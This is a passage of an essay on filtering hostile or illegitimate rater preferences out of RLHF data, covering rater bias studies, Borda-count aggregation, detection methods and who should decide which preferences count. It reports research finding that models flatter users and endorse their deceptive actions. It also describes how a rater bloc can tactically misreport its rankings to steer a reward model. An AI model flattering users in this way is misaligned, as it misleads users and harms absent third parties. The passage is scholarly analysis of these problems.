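A model can resemble prejudiced raters without having learned from them. Sap and colleagues compared their workers' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool that estimates how toxic a text is. For anti-Black posts, the tool's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of workers high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the other workers. Both correlations were weak, and the difference between them was borderline statistically significant. The tool wasn't trained on these workers' labels, so the result shows only a resemblance.

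Training experiments give better evidence because the researchers choose whose labels to train on. Pofcher and colleagues trained separate copies of an open language model on the labels of Republicans, Democrats and independents, and the copies disagreed considerably about new, unlabeled comments. These models were classifiers, so they sorted comments but didn't write replies. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* went further by fine-tuning language models on the preferences of different social groups, and these models also behaved differently from one another.

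*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) examines what could happen if Democrats and Republicans give feedback to different AI systems. It used real answers to Pew Research Center surveys to create synthetic feedback from each party. It trained models on the 500 questions on which the parties disagreed most and tested them on 160 other divisive questions. Such feedback can push models apart politically, but the effect is easier to produce with the most divisive questions, and ordinary users mostly ask about other things.

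These experiments train a model on one group's ratings at a time. Ordinary RLHF mixes everyone's ratings, so a small hostile minority would usually be outweighed, as long as other people rated the same or similar replies. Pofcher and colleagues combined the three labels on each comment by majority vote, so one prejudiced rater couldn't decide the result if the other two agreed. But all three raters gave different labels to 11.3 percent of the comments, and the combined data left those out. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater, so nobody else could outvote a hostile rater on the same comparison.

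Mixed ratings can still produce a one-sided model. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers to survey questions before this training, and afterward their answers were about as consistent as those of strong partisans. Training may have magnified a modest majority among the raters, as in the ten-rater example. Other parts of the training could also explain the shift, because it uses example answers and refusals as well as raters' comparisons.

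Some evidence is reassuring. Pofcher and colleagues found that language models they hadn't trained themselves agreed more with liberal raters about comments on gay, bisexual and transgender people. Any hostility among the people who rated those models' outputs evidently hadn't made the models label comments as the most hostile raters did. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) tested three models on four labeling tasks and found that demographic differences weren't the main reason a model agreed with some annotators more than others. The models did worst on texts that the annotators disagreed about.

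But that kind of average can hide bias about particular targets. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated AI judges' thresholds for labeling comments hateful, and whether those thresholds depend on which group a comment targets. The threshold shifted significantly in 82 of 126 combinations of judge and target group. The judges generally had a higher threshold for labeling comments about gay people hateful. For comments about Black people, some judges were stricter than expected and others more lenient.

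*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that changing only the name attached to a text could change a model's judgment of the writer's character and competence. When asked whom to hire, though, the models favored applicants with minority names. Neither study establishes whether such biases came from human raters or from the models' initial training text. But if developers use such models in place of human raters, the biases could pass into the next model.

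Researchers have shown that differences between groups of raters can pass into models trained on each group's labels. They have shown the link with racist beliefs only in labels, and the preference for high-status people only in human judgments. None of these studies tested whether the ill will of a few raters in a mixed pool changes how an assistant treats someone like W. It could, most easily where hostile raters are a majority or each comparison has a single rater, but the evidence is still indirect.

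### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

A preference for being agreed with may harm absent people more than hostile preferences do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

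They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who got replies that took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies as better, trusted the AI more, and were more willing to use it again.

Most of these participants probably didn't want the other person to suffer. Someone who has quarreled with her sister wants to hear that she behaved well, and she would be just as pleased if her sister ended up happy too. Her preference is personal by the earlier test. The sister still loses an apology she may have deserved, and she can't tell the AI her side of the story. This preference is also likely far more common than spite, because almost everyone prefers to be told they are right. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites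 earlier research that found RLHF encourages this sort of flattery.

Harsanyi's filter keeps the user's rating because it contains no malice, and Dworkin's keeps it because it concerns her own life. Dworkin's filter could also make the problem worse. Suppose 100 users rate replies about their own quarrels, and 80 of them prefer the flattering reply to a balanced one. Another 100 people with no stake in the quarrels compare the same replies, and 90 prefer the balanced one because it is fairer to the person who isn't there. If every rating counts, the balanced reply wins 110 to 90. But Dworkin's filter would discard the outsiders' ratings, so the flattering reply would win 80 to 20.

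## Whether hostile preferences can be identified from ratings

A developer who wants to leave out hostile ratings has to find them first. A comparison records which reply a rater chose but not why. Suppose 100 raters compare the landlord's two letters and 60 pick the harsh one. Any of these three pools of raters would produce that result.

| Reason for the choice | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
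| Wants the tenant humiliated | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Believes people should pay what they owe | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| Misread the letters or clicked the wrong one | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Followed an instruction to pick the more effective letter | 2 | 5 | 35 |
| **Total for the harsh letter** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total for the mild letter** | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the developer could remove only the hostile ratings, the mild letter would win 40 to 10 in the first pool. The harsh letter would still win 55 to 40 in the second pool and 60 to 40 in the third. But the developer sees the same data in all three cases, and adding raters in the same proportions wouldn't help.

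### Asking twice, and allowing no answer

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how little anonymous forced choices reveal. They describe raters' answers to a comparison with three numbers. The first, μ, is the average lean toward one reply, from −1 to 1. The second, τ, measures lasting disagreement between raters. The third, α, is the share of answers that would have been a tie, a refusal or "can't compare" if the form had allowed it. Forced choices determine only μ. If people without a preference pick at random, the other two numbers can take any values of zero or more that satisfy

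α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For the two letters, μ is 0.2. It might be that 60 raters always pick the harsh letter and 40 always pick the other, which makes τ 0.96 and α zero. Each rater might instead have a 60 percent chance of picking the harsh letter, which makes both τ and α zero. Or 20 raters might want the harsh letter while the other 80 don't care and pick at random, which makes τ 0.16 and α 0.8.

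Asking each rater the same question twice helps separate these cases. Raters in fixed camps never contradict themselves, waverers do so 48 percent of the time, and raters in the mostly indifferent pool do so 40 percent of the time. Two different raters disagree 48 percent of the time in every case. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the rate of disagreement among raters and the rate of self-contradiction is always τ/2. Since α can be measured with a "no preference" button, repeated questions and the button together determine all three numbers.

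The answers still don't reveal motives. A rater who despises the tenant and a rater who believes debts should be paid will both give the same answer twice, and neither will press the button. Adding a firm letter that demands the full sum without calling anyone a freeloader would separate them better, because the second rater would probably switch to it and the first might not. But a rater who thinks insults work would also keep choosing the harsh letter.

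### How a hostile bloc can change the ranking

The reward model doesn't know who made each choice, let alone why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that influences a rater but is absent from the reward model's input "hidden context". They prove that, when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another reply:

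BC(a) = average over the other replies b of P(a rater prefers a to b)

Their formula also compares each reply with itself, which doesn't affect the order. The reward model scores a above b exactly when a's Borda count, BC(a), is greater than BC(b). The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any reply any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimization also ranks replies by Borda count.

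With two replies, the Borda count favors whichever reply more raters prefer. With three, a hostile minority can sometimes change which reply wins by misreporting its ranking. Suppose six raters rank the respectful reply about W first, the cold one second and the demeaning one last, and four hostile raters have the opposite ranking. The table shows the Borda counts if the hostile raters answer sincerely, and if they pretend to like the cold reply best and the respectful one least.

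| Reply | Sincere answers | Tactical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cold | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Demeaning | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The respectful reply beats each of the others by 6 to 4 in both cases. But when the hostile raters answer tactically, all ten raters rank the cold reply above the demeaning one, which raises the cold reply's average to 0.7. Training then favors the cold reply, even though the respectful one would beat it in a direct vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count.

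The result also depends on which replies the developer includes. If only two of the four hostile raters answer tactically, the respectful and cold replies tie at 0.6. Adding a second demeaning reply, almost identical to the first, raises the cold reply's score to about 0.67 and leaves the respectful one's at 0.6. Conitzer and colleagues warn that near-duplicates are common among chatbot replies and that the Borda count handles them badly.

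Tactical answers also make hostility harder to find. The four raters no longer choose the demeaning reply over the cold one, so they look like people who prefer a brisk style. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that raters gain nothing by misreporting in a different setting. In that setting, raters always choose the side they favor, and the trained model behaves, on average, as if it settled each pair by copying a randomly drawn rater. The tactic works for the four raters because training pushes the assistant toward the single highest-scoring reply.

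Well-meaning raters can also have tactical reasons to give extreme scores. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 but expects two others to give it 6. Giving it 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to her real opinion. A developer who treated very low scores as a sign of contempt would misjudge her.

### Detecting disagreement without its cause

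Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data is affecting raters' choices. The method also calculates r² for the whole dataset, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies.

The method was tested on Anthropic's early data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method had detected the mixture without any information about which rater had which task.

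Different instructions were enough to cause the disagreement in that test, even if no rater was hostile. A similar fall could occur if half the raters hated W, or if the raters sincerely disagreed about what she deserved. A developer can use the method to find replies to look into, but not to identify the raters responsible or determine whether their reasons are bad.

The researchers also tried scoring each reply by the low end of its range, which penalizes replies that divide people. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, one version scored the harmful reply higher 13 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a standard reward model. This method might not help W, because the respectful and demeaning replies both divide the raters sharply, while the cold reply is nobody's last choice if everyone answers sincerely. The cold reply might well score highest as a result.

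Ordinary accuracy checks may not reveal hostile ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed randomly chosen labels before training reward models. Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster, and halved in one model once about 16 percent of the labels were wrong. A hostile bloc's errors wouldn't be random, but they could be just as hard to detect from overall accuracy.

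### Asking raters for their reasons

The most direct method is to ask raters why they chose a reply. This identifies raters who are openly hostile, such as those who left homophobic remarks in a feedback box. Raters who want to hide their hostility can give a reason like "B is clearer", which nobody can disprove.

Even sincere explanations may be unreliable. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of the time. One had picked a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other reply, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

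These choices were mostly dull, and a person who hated W would be more likely to notice if a page credited him with kindness. Wu cites earlier research in which people noticed between a third and a half of such switches in their moral and political attitudes. Some of Wu's participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, although they hadn't reported the switch. Explanations therefore contain some information, but they are weak grounds for removing a rater. For example, a rater who writes that the tenant is a freeloader could be wrongly flagged for repeating the letter's wording.

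Conitzer and colleagues suggest having raters justify their rankings by how well each reply satisfies principles from a fixed list. Malice wouldn't be on the list, so a hostile rater would have to give another reason, such as that the demeaning reply is more accurate. The two replies about W contain the same information, so a developer could reject that claim without knowing the rater's motive. But the rater could still get his ranking accepted by citing a vaguer principle, such as tone.

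### Separating what raters want for themselves

A developer can also ask raters which reply they would want if it were about them. Someone who wants respect for himself and contempt for W is at least applying different standards. Economists run a more careful version of this test by independently varying the payoffs to a participant and to another person. Bruhin and colleagues sorted students into altruistic and envious types this way, which is some evidence that the method can work when real money is at stake.

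With ratings, a difference between the two answers can have causes other than hostility. The rater may believe that W did something wrong and that he himself did not, or he may be the man on the waiting list for the tenant's apartment. The test also misses a fanatic who would accept the same treatment himself. Even honest choices can leave the motive unclear, as with the envious and unenvious Alices in Russell's model.

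A hostile rater can easily hide his hostility by saying that he wouldn't mind being insulted, since the answer has no consequences for him. He might answer more honestly if the developer gave him an assistant that treated him the way he said he would accept, although some people would enjoy the insults.

### Changing only the person described

A developer can test for hostile preferences by showing a rater the same two replies at widely separated times and changing only whom they describe. This identity swap relies on the rater's behavior instead of what he says about himself. If he picks the demeaning reply for one person and the respectful reply for otherwise identical people, he is treating that person differently, whatever reason he gives.

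Economists test employers in a similar way, by sending fictitious job applications with names that suggest different races. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020) examines how well such experiments can identify individual employers that discriminate. In a model fitted to one experiment, about 17 percent of employers discriminated against Black applicants. If a regulator sent each employer five applications with each kind of name and investigated only those at least 80 percent likely to be discriminating, it would catch about 7.5 percent of the discriminating employers and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2 percent of the others.

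Out of 1,000 employers, that means the regulator would correctly identify about 13 of the 170 that discriminate, missing more than nine in ten, and wrongly investigate one or two of the other 830. Kline and Walters found that a less careful rule, a conventional statistical test at the 1 percent level with only two applications of each kind, would lead mostly to mistaken investigations.

Raters should be easier to test than employers, because a rater makes a choice every time and may make hundreds, while most employers never respond to most applications. The developer would still need to know roughly how common unequal treatment is among raters, because the regulator's 80 percent threshold depends on that kind of information.

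Unequal treatment isn't always hostile. A rater may want gentler language for a group that often suffers abuse, or think that a joke about a senator is fair when the same joke about a private citizen isn't. Adding a version about an unnamed person shows whether the rater is unusually harsh to W or unusually kind to someone else. But this comparison can't distinguish malice toward W's group from a moral belief about that group, and it can't detect a sadist who is equally cruel to everyone.

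A hostile rater who suspects a test can hide by giving the same answer for every name. Unless he is willing to demean everyone, he then has to choose the respectful reply about W. Hiding therefore removes some of the harm, at least on comparisons he thinks might be tests. None of the other methods has this advantage. The developer can also discount only the ratings that change with the name, without deciding whether the rater is malicious.

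### Building a model of each rater

Developers who record who supplied each rating can estimate each rater's preferences separately. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a method that infers a hidden variable for each user and adjusts the reward model to it. The method is meant for personalization, but a developer could use a similar one to look for raters who consistently favor outputs that express contempt toward one group.

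Such estimates depend on the features chosen. Wojtowicz and colleagues, who fit preferences to each person's own choices, acknowledge that their results hold only approximately if the features leave out part of what people care about. If no feature captures contempt, the estimates could fail to separate it from a taste for brisk replies, and a developer might then flag people who merely like brevity. A rater may also make few comparisons that concern any particular group, so the estimate of hostility toward that group, which matters most, could be the least certain. As with troll detection, a rater can hide hostility to one group by rating everything else conscientiously.

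Conitzer and colleagues consider models that use a rater's personal features to predict how he would rate a new reply. These models need less data from each person, but using them to look for hostility would mean suspecting people because others with similar features were hostile. An estimate based on a person's own ratings avoids this unfairness, but it still doesn't explain why he chose those ratings.

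Another possibility is to ignore motives and measure effects. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate how much each rater's participation raises or lowers every other rater's welfare. A large loss to others doesn't prove ill will, because a person with strong and unusual needs can also cause one. If W isn't a rater, the calculation leaves out her loss.

### Questionnaires and rare traits

Attitude questionnaires are supported by some of the best evidence. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between workers' racist beliefs and how racist they rated anti-Black posts, which is strong for a group but weak for judging individuals. If both measures follow a bell curve and a developer removes the 10 percent of raters with the most racist beliefs, only about 37 percent of those removed will be among the 10 percent most lenient toward the posts. Lenient raters also aren't necessarily malicious,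 and prejudiced people who want the job can usually guess which answers the developer wants.

When hostile raters are rare, W has less need to screen them out, and a larger share of the raters a screen removes are innocent. Suppose 20 of 1,000 raters are hostile to W's group, and a screen flags 90 percent of hostile raters and 5 percent of the others. It removes 18 hostile raters and 49 innocent ones, so 73 percent of those removed are innocent. If half the pool were hostile, the same screen would remove 450 hostile raters and 25 innocent ones, and about 5 percent of those removed would be innocent.

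A second test can reduce the errors. If the developer removes only raters who fail two equally accurate tests, it will remove about 16 of the 20 hostile raters and two or three innocent ones, provided the tests' mistakes are unrelated. They may not be, since someone who fails a questionnaire because she opposes censorship may fail a test based on her ratings for the same reason. Identity swaps would be a better second test than another questionnaire, because opposing censorship shouldn't make her treat W differently from other people.

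A developer also couldn't know the 90 and 95 percent figures. Kline and Walters could define discrimination by what employers do, but hostility is a motive, and there is no record of raters' motives to check guesses against. A developer might test the screen on people who admit their hatred, but they are the easiest to catch, so the screen would look more accurate than it is.

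## Who should decide which preferences are illegitimate

Even if a developer knew every rater's motives, someone would still have to decide which motives disqualify a rating. The developer could decide, or leave the decision to the law, the raters themselves, a panel of citizens, or the groups an output affects. All five would probably exclude sadism, but their decisions are much more likely to differ on a religious objection to a same-sex wedding.

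### Two men plan a wedding

Suppose two men ask an assistant to help plan their wedding, and a hundred raters compare a reply that helps with one that politely declines. Forty prefer the helpful reply, including four who would like the same help one day. Fifty prefer the refusal because their religion teaches that marriage is between a man and a woman, though they wish the couple no harm. The other ten prefer the refusal because they despise gay men.

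| Ratings that count | For helping | For declining |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 40 | 60 |
| All except the contemptuous ones | 40 | 50 |
| All except the contemptuous and the religious objections | 40 | 0 |
| Only personal preferences | 4 | 0 |

Leaving out contempt, as Harsanyi would, doesn't help the couple. They get help only if someone rules that the religious objections shouldn't count.

The fifty have a reasonable complaint about such a ruling. They aren't malicious, and many would say their faith is the most serious thing in their lives. But they are asking for two strangers to be refused a service, while giving up nothing themselves. A religious rater who doesn't want to work on the couple's plans at all has a much stronger claim. The developer can excuse him from those comparisons without giving him a say in what the couple gets.

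### Leaving it to the developer

Someone has to make the first decision about which preferences are illegitimate, and society as a whole can't. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, divides the design of any system that follows collective values into three choices: whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The designers can't settle these choices by consulting society's values, because the choices determine what those values turn out to be. A rule about illegitimate preferences must also be set before society's values can be measured. The developer also knows the data, can correct mistakes quickly, and is answerable for the product in a way that anonymous raters are not.

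The problem with letting developers decide is that they have interests of their own. Baum points out that designers could choose whichever ethically defensible option gives the result they want. The wedding table gives them several to choose from. Smart could defend the first row and Harsanyi the second. A rule that counts only the preferences the couple would approve of gives the third, and Dworkin's filter gives the fourth. A company could cite Smart to protect its sales in a conservative country, or Dworkin to protect its reputation in San Francisco, without disclosing its commercial motive.

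Conitzer and colleagues discuss whether developers should correct for quirks in how people answer, such as the indecision some people show when asked who should get a kidney. A correction requires a theory of what people "truly" value, and Conitzer and colleagues ask whether such true values exist. They also ask whether someone could abuse the power to make corrections by removing inconvenient feedback.

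A developer could abuse a filter for hostility especially easily, because the filter discredits the people it removes. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that harshly criticizes the developer's chief executive, and 40 prefer a gentler one. Resentment is on Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences. If the developer classifies 25 of the 60 as resentful and excludes them, the gentler answer wins 40 to 35. Some of the 25 may really be resentful, perhaps because the company laid them off, so an outsider would find it hard to prove bad faith.

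Democracies have plenty of experience with rules that affect whose preferences count. Baum's examples from the United States include gerrymandering, voter identification requirements and laws that stop people with felony convictions from voting. Each has a public justification, but politicians' positions on them often match their party's interests.

A developer that wants to overrule its raters should say so. In the wedding case, a developer may well decide that its assistant should help. It could announce this as its own policy, or it could discard sixty ratings and announce that raters favor helping by 40 to 0. The assistant would behave the same either way, but the second announcement would be misleading. Baum compares this sort of practice to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to look legitimate.

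### What courts and a German commission refused to count

Judges have long dealt with other people's prejudices. In 1967 Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant with Pan American, which hired only women for the job. A trial court found that passengers overwhelmingly preferred stewardesses and accepted a psychiatrist's testimony that women were better at meeting passengers' psychological needs in an airplane cabin. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit nevertheless ruled for Diaz in *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971).

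American law barred employers from restricting a job to one sex unless this was reasonably necessary to the business. The court held that an airline's business is to carry people safely, and that a soothing manner is "tangential" to it. The judges wrote that it would be anomalous to let "the preferences and prejudices of the customers" decide whether discrimination was lawful, when the law was largely meant to overcome those prejudices. They would consider customers' preferences only if the company could not otherwise perform its primary function.

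Pan American replied that its passengers weren't thinking in stereotypes and simply liked the service women gave. The court didn't need to decide whether this was true, or which passengers were prejudiced. Because the service was tangential to the airline's business, passengers' preference for it couldn't justify excluding men, whatever their reasons.

*Palmore v. Sidoti*, a custody case from Tampa, Florida, went further because the judge claimed only to be predicting other people's prejudice (McClain, 2020). Linda Sidoti, a white woman, had custody of her young daughter after a divorce. Her former husband asked for custody after she began living with Charles Palmore, a Black man, whom she soon married. The judge found nothing wrong with either parent's devotion or home, or with Palmore's respectability, but he thought other children would inevitably stigmatize the girl, so he gave custody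 to her father.

In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. The justices accepted that prejudice was real and might well cause the girl stress, but held that this was no reason to take her from her mother. They wrote that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

This principle covers ratings that a filter for ill will would keep. Suppose raters prefer an assistant that advises a white mother not to marry a Black man, because they want to spare her child from bullying. Their motive is kind, so Harsanyi's rule counts their preference. But an assistant that followed that preference would let the bullies' prejudice determine its advice about whom the mother should marry.

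The rules issued by Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) prohibit self-driving cars from distinguishing between possible victims of an unavoidable accident based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be acceptable under the rules. The prohibition excludes the preference for sparing the young, which was among the strongest that visitors to the Moral Machine website expressed.

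The conflict between this rule and public opinion may be smaller than it looks. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray repeated the Moral Machine exercise but let people choose equal treatment, an option the original had not offered. People overwhelmingly wanted cars to treat human lives equally and ignore gender, age and status. So a rule that seems to override the public can turn out to be what people want when they are given that option.

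The argument for letting the law decide is that judges and commissions give public reasons and their rules apply to everyone. They also tend to restrict decisions rather than examine the people who hold the preferences, so their rules work like the fixed minimum standards that some writers want for AI outputs.

But the law covers only a small part of what raters decide. It regulates hiring and custody closely but rarely governs how politely people must speak of W. The constitutional guarantee in the Palmore case binds governments, not private companies. Laws also reflect the prejudices of the people who make them. Florida banned interracial marriage until 1967, so a developer who deferred to Florida law in 1960 would have given effect to the bias that the Supreme Court later rejected.

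In the wedding case, the answer depends heavily on the country. Where same-sex marriage is legal and businesses may not turn gay customers away, the reasoning in the Diaz case favors the couple. The objectors are like the passengers who preferred stewardesses, and an assistant can perform its primary function without satisfying them. But most countries don't allow same-sex marriage, and human rights law doesn't settle the question because governments disagree about whether the right to marry covers same-sex couples.

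The law also protects the objectors. The statute that Diaz relied on forbids employers to discriminate by religion as well as by sex, so a company that dismissed employees from its rating team for their beliefs could be sued. In 2023 the US Supreme Court also ruled that Colorado could not force a website designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples against her beliefs. That ruling supports excusing a religious rater from the couple's comparisons, but it doesn't give him the right to decide what someone else's assistant writes for them.

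### A second vote by the raters

Raters could instead vote on which considerations should count, separately from their votes on particular replies. People are often biased in ways they themselves reject. Someone who has never noticed that she is harsher toward immigrants may sincerely agree, when asked in general terms, that nationality shouldn't matter.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried something similar in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the largest possible set of swaps. Several sets are often equally large, so the researchers wanted to know which patients people would favor when breaking ties.

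They first asked 100 people recruited online to name four traits that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. They kept a category only if more people said to consider it than to ignore it, and dropped traits the existing system already used.

| Trait | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
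|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behavior, such as drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Having dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future health | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed only in age, drinking habits and history of skin cancer. In simulations that used these choices to break ties, the most favored patients got a match nearly twice as often as the least favored.

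Freedman and colleagues report that most participants didn't consider race an acceptable reason to favor a patient. The researchers therefore left race out of the patient descriptions, so the algorithm couldn't learn to use it directly. They acknowledge that subtler biases could remain.

The vote did much less to protect patients with a criminal record. That trait passed by 9 to 4, so at least 87 of the 100 participants never mentioned it. Freedman and colleagues note that 30 might have said yes if asked directly, and nobody knows how many would have said no. The trait had no effect in the end only because the researchers used just the three most popular categories.

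Heavy drinking raises a harder problem. Participants penalized it more than skin cancer in remission. Some may have thought that a heavy drinker would benefit less from a new kidney, and others that he deserved it less. A vote on which traits people may consider cannot allow one of these reasons and exclude the other.

A developer could use the same method for the wedding. If raters agreed that the partners' sexes shouldn't affect how much help a couple gets, the developer could remove that detail from the prompt and show everyone a request from "a couple". The religious raters would then judge the seating plan like everyone else, and the developer wouldn't have to exclude anyone. This works only when raters don't need the missing detail, and they would need it to judge advice on finding a church that marries two men.

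### Who votes on who may vote?

Raters who dislike W can also vote against protecting her. Suppose the ten raters vote on a rule that contempt for W shouldn't count. The five hostile raters oppose it, W and her three well-wishers support it, the indifferent rater abstains, and the rule fails 5 to 4. If the hostile raters can't vote, it passes 4 to 0.

Somebody then has to decide whether the hostile raters may vote on the rule. If all ten raters vote on that question, the same five can win again. An external preference strong enough to distort the original count can also distort every later vote about what to count.

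The regress has to end with a decision that no vote has authorized. Baum reports that the social choice researcher Mahendra Prasad called this the "democratic imposition problem," because someone has to impose some values to set up even a fair procedure. Every democracy began with somebody deciding who could take part in the first election, so the problem isn't unique to AI. But because of it, a developer can't avoid responsibility by holding another vote.

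Sometimes the starting point makes no difference. Suppose the hundred raters consider two rules about the wedding. The narrow rule is that religious objections to this couple's marriage shouldn't count. The general rule is that an assistant shouldn't refuse lawful help because other people disapprove of the user's religion or way of life. Both rules have the support of the forty raters who favor helping. Twenty of the fifty religious objectors support the general rule, because their own faith is widely disliked and they might want help planning a baptism.

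| Who votes | Narrow rule | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 raters | fails, 40 to 60 | passes, 60 to 40 |
| Everyone except the ten contemptuous raters | fails, 40 to 50 | passes, 60 to 30 |
| Only the forty who favor helping | passes, 40 to 0 | passes, 40 to 0 |

Whether the narrow rule passes depends on who may vote, so a vote on it settles very little. The general rule passes no matter who votes, and a developer can adopt it without first deciding whether the religious raters' preferences are legitimate. Passing no matter who votes is a useful test for a second vote, though not every dispute will have a rule that meets it. For example, people in W's position may be disliked for reasons that members of the majority never expect anyone to hold against them.

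Whoever writes the question still has a lot of power over the outcome. People might answer "Should assistants ignore people's religious beliefs?" very differently from a question about the general rule, although the two overlap. Baum lists loaded survey questions among the ways designers can manipulate a result.

### A panel of citizens

A panel drawn by lot from the public has no product to sell. Unlike a crowd of raters, it can also hear from the couple and a clergyman, ask questions, and take a weekend to think.

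Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing on research into how to select citizens' assemblies that reflect the whole population. They also consider letting people affected by an AI system elect representatives, or delegate their say to someone they trust, who could delegate it again.

A representative panel reproduces the public's views, including its prejudices. If six in ten citizens want the assistant to turn the couple away, about six in ten panelists will start out with that view. A small minority may also have no members on the panel. If 5 percent of the public is gay, a panel of 40 people drawn at random would have no gay members about 13 percent of the time. The organizers could guarantee a proportional share by sampling each group separately, but that would be only two seats. Those two members could tell the others what a refusal feels like, which may matter a lot, but the other 38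 could still outvote them.

Allocating seats in proportion to population can also perpetuate past injustice. Baum gives the example of Indigenous peoples in the Americas, once the only inhabitants and now a small minority, partly because of genocide. A panel that matched today's population would give them few seats as a result.

The organizers also have to decide which public to sample. A panel in the Netherlands and one in Nigeria would probably reach opposite conclusions about the wedding. A developer could follow each panel in its own country, and Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate systems for populations with different values. A couple in the less tolerant country would then get no help, and would likely have fewer other places to ask.

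The transport minister appointed the German commission's fourteen members, who included legal scholars, engineers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, and the heads of an automobile club and a consumer federation. They met in five plenary sessions, heard from outside experts and rode in test vehicles. The line "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies" appears above TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with one of the members.

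That is a fair complaint about programmers, but the commission did include carmakers. One member sat on Daimler's management board and another ran research and development at Volkswagen. No member represented an organization of older or disabled people, yet the commission's rule on personal features protects them. This suggests that members' willingness to reason in general terms can matter as much as whom they resemble. However, fourteen appointees have a weaker claim to speak for the public than a random sample does, and a different minister could have appointed different people.

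In the wedding case, a panel's main advantage over a vote is that it can look for an arrangement instead of choosing a side. It might decide that assistants should help with any lawful wedding, but that users can ask for answers that reflect their own faith. A Catholic planning her own marriage could then get an assistant that follows Catholic teaching. Her preference would be personal, and the two men would lose nothing if it were satisfied.

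### Asking the people affected

People who have been targets of contempt often recognize it sooner than others do. Gay raters, for example, might notice that a reply congratulates one couple warmly but only gives another a list of venues. They are also the ones harmed if the filter misses something. These are good reasons to consult them about where to draw the line.

Deciding who is affected is harder. Baum describes two principles from the philosophy of democracy. Under the all-subjected principle, people should have a say in decisions that bind them, and under the all-affected principle, they should have one in decisions that have consequences for them.

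The couple qualify under both, because the assistant will either help them or turn them away. The religious objectors are not bound by the decision, since nobody is making them enter a same-sex marriage or attend the wedding. But they could claim to be affected. Some would be distressed to know that an assistant they use helps arrange what they regard as a sin, and others would say it weakens marriage for everyone.

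A developer could answer that distress at how other people live doesn't count as being affected. That may be right, but it assumes Dworkin's view that external preferences have no claim, and the affected groups were supposed to decide whether to accept that view. So the regress returns as a dispute about who belongs in the affected group.

Giving every group the final say would also let each one judge its own case. A church could declare any criticism of its doctrine hostile. A gay rights group could declare an assistant's answer hostile even if it accurately explains to a curious student why some religions oppose same-sex marriage. Members of a group also disagree with each other, and the people who claim to represent them may be stricter or more lenient than most members. And if two groups have the final say over connected questions, there may be no acceptable result, as in Sen's paradox.

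It seems better to let affected groups propose which preferences to exclude and have someone else decide. In the wedding case, gay couples could argue that strangers' disapproval is no reason to refuse them help, and religious groups could ask for protection from replies that mock their beliefs. The general rule about lawful help already covers part of what both groups want.

### Published criteria, two sets of results and appeals

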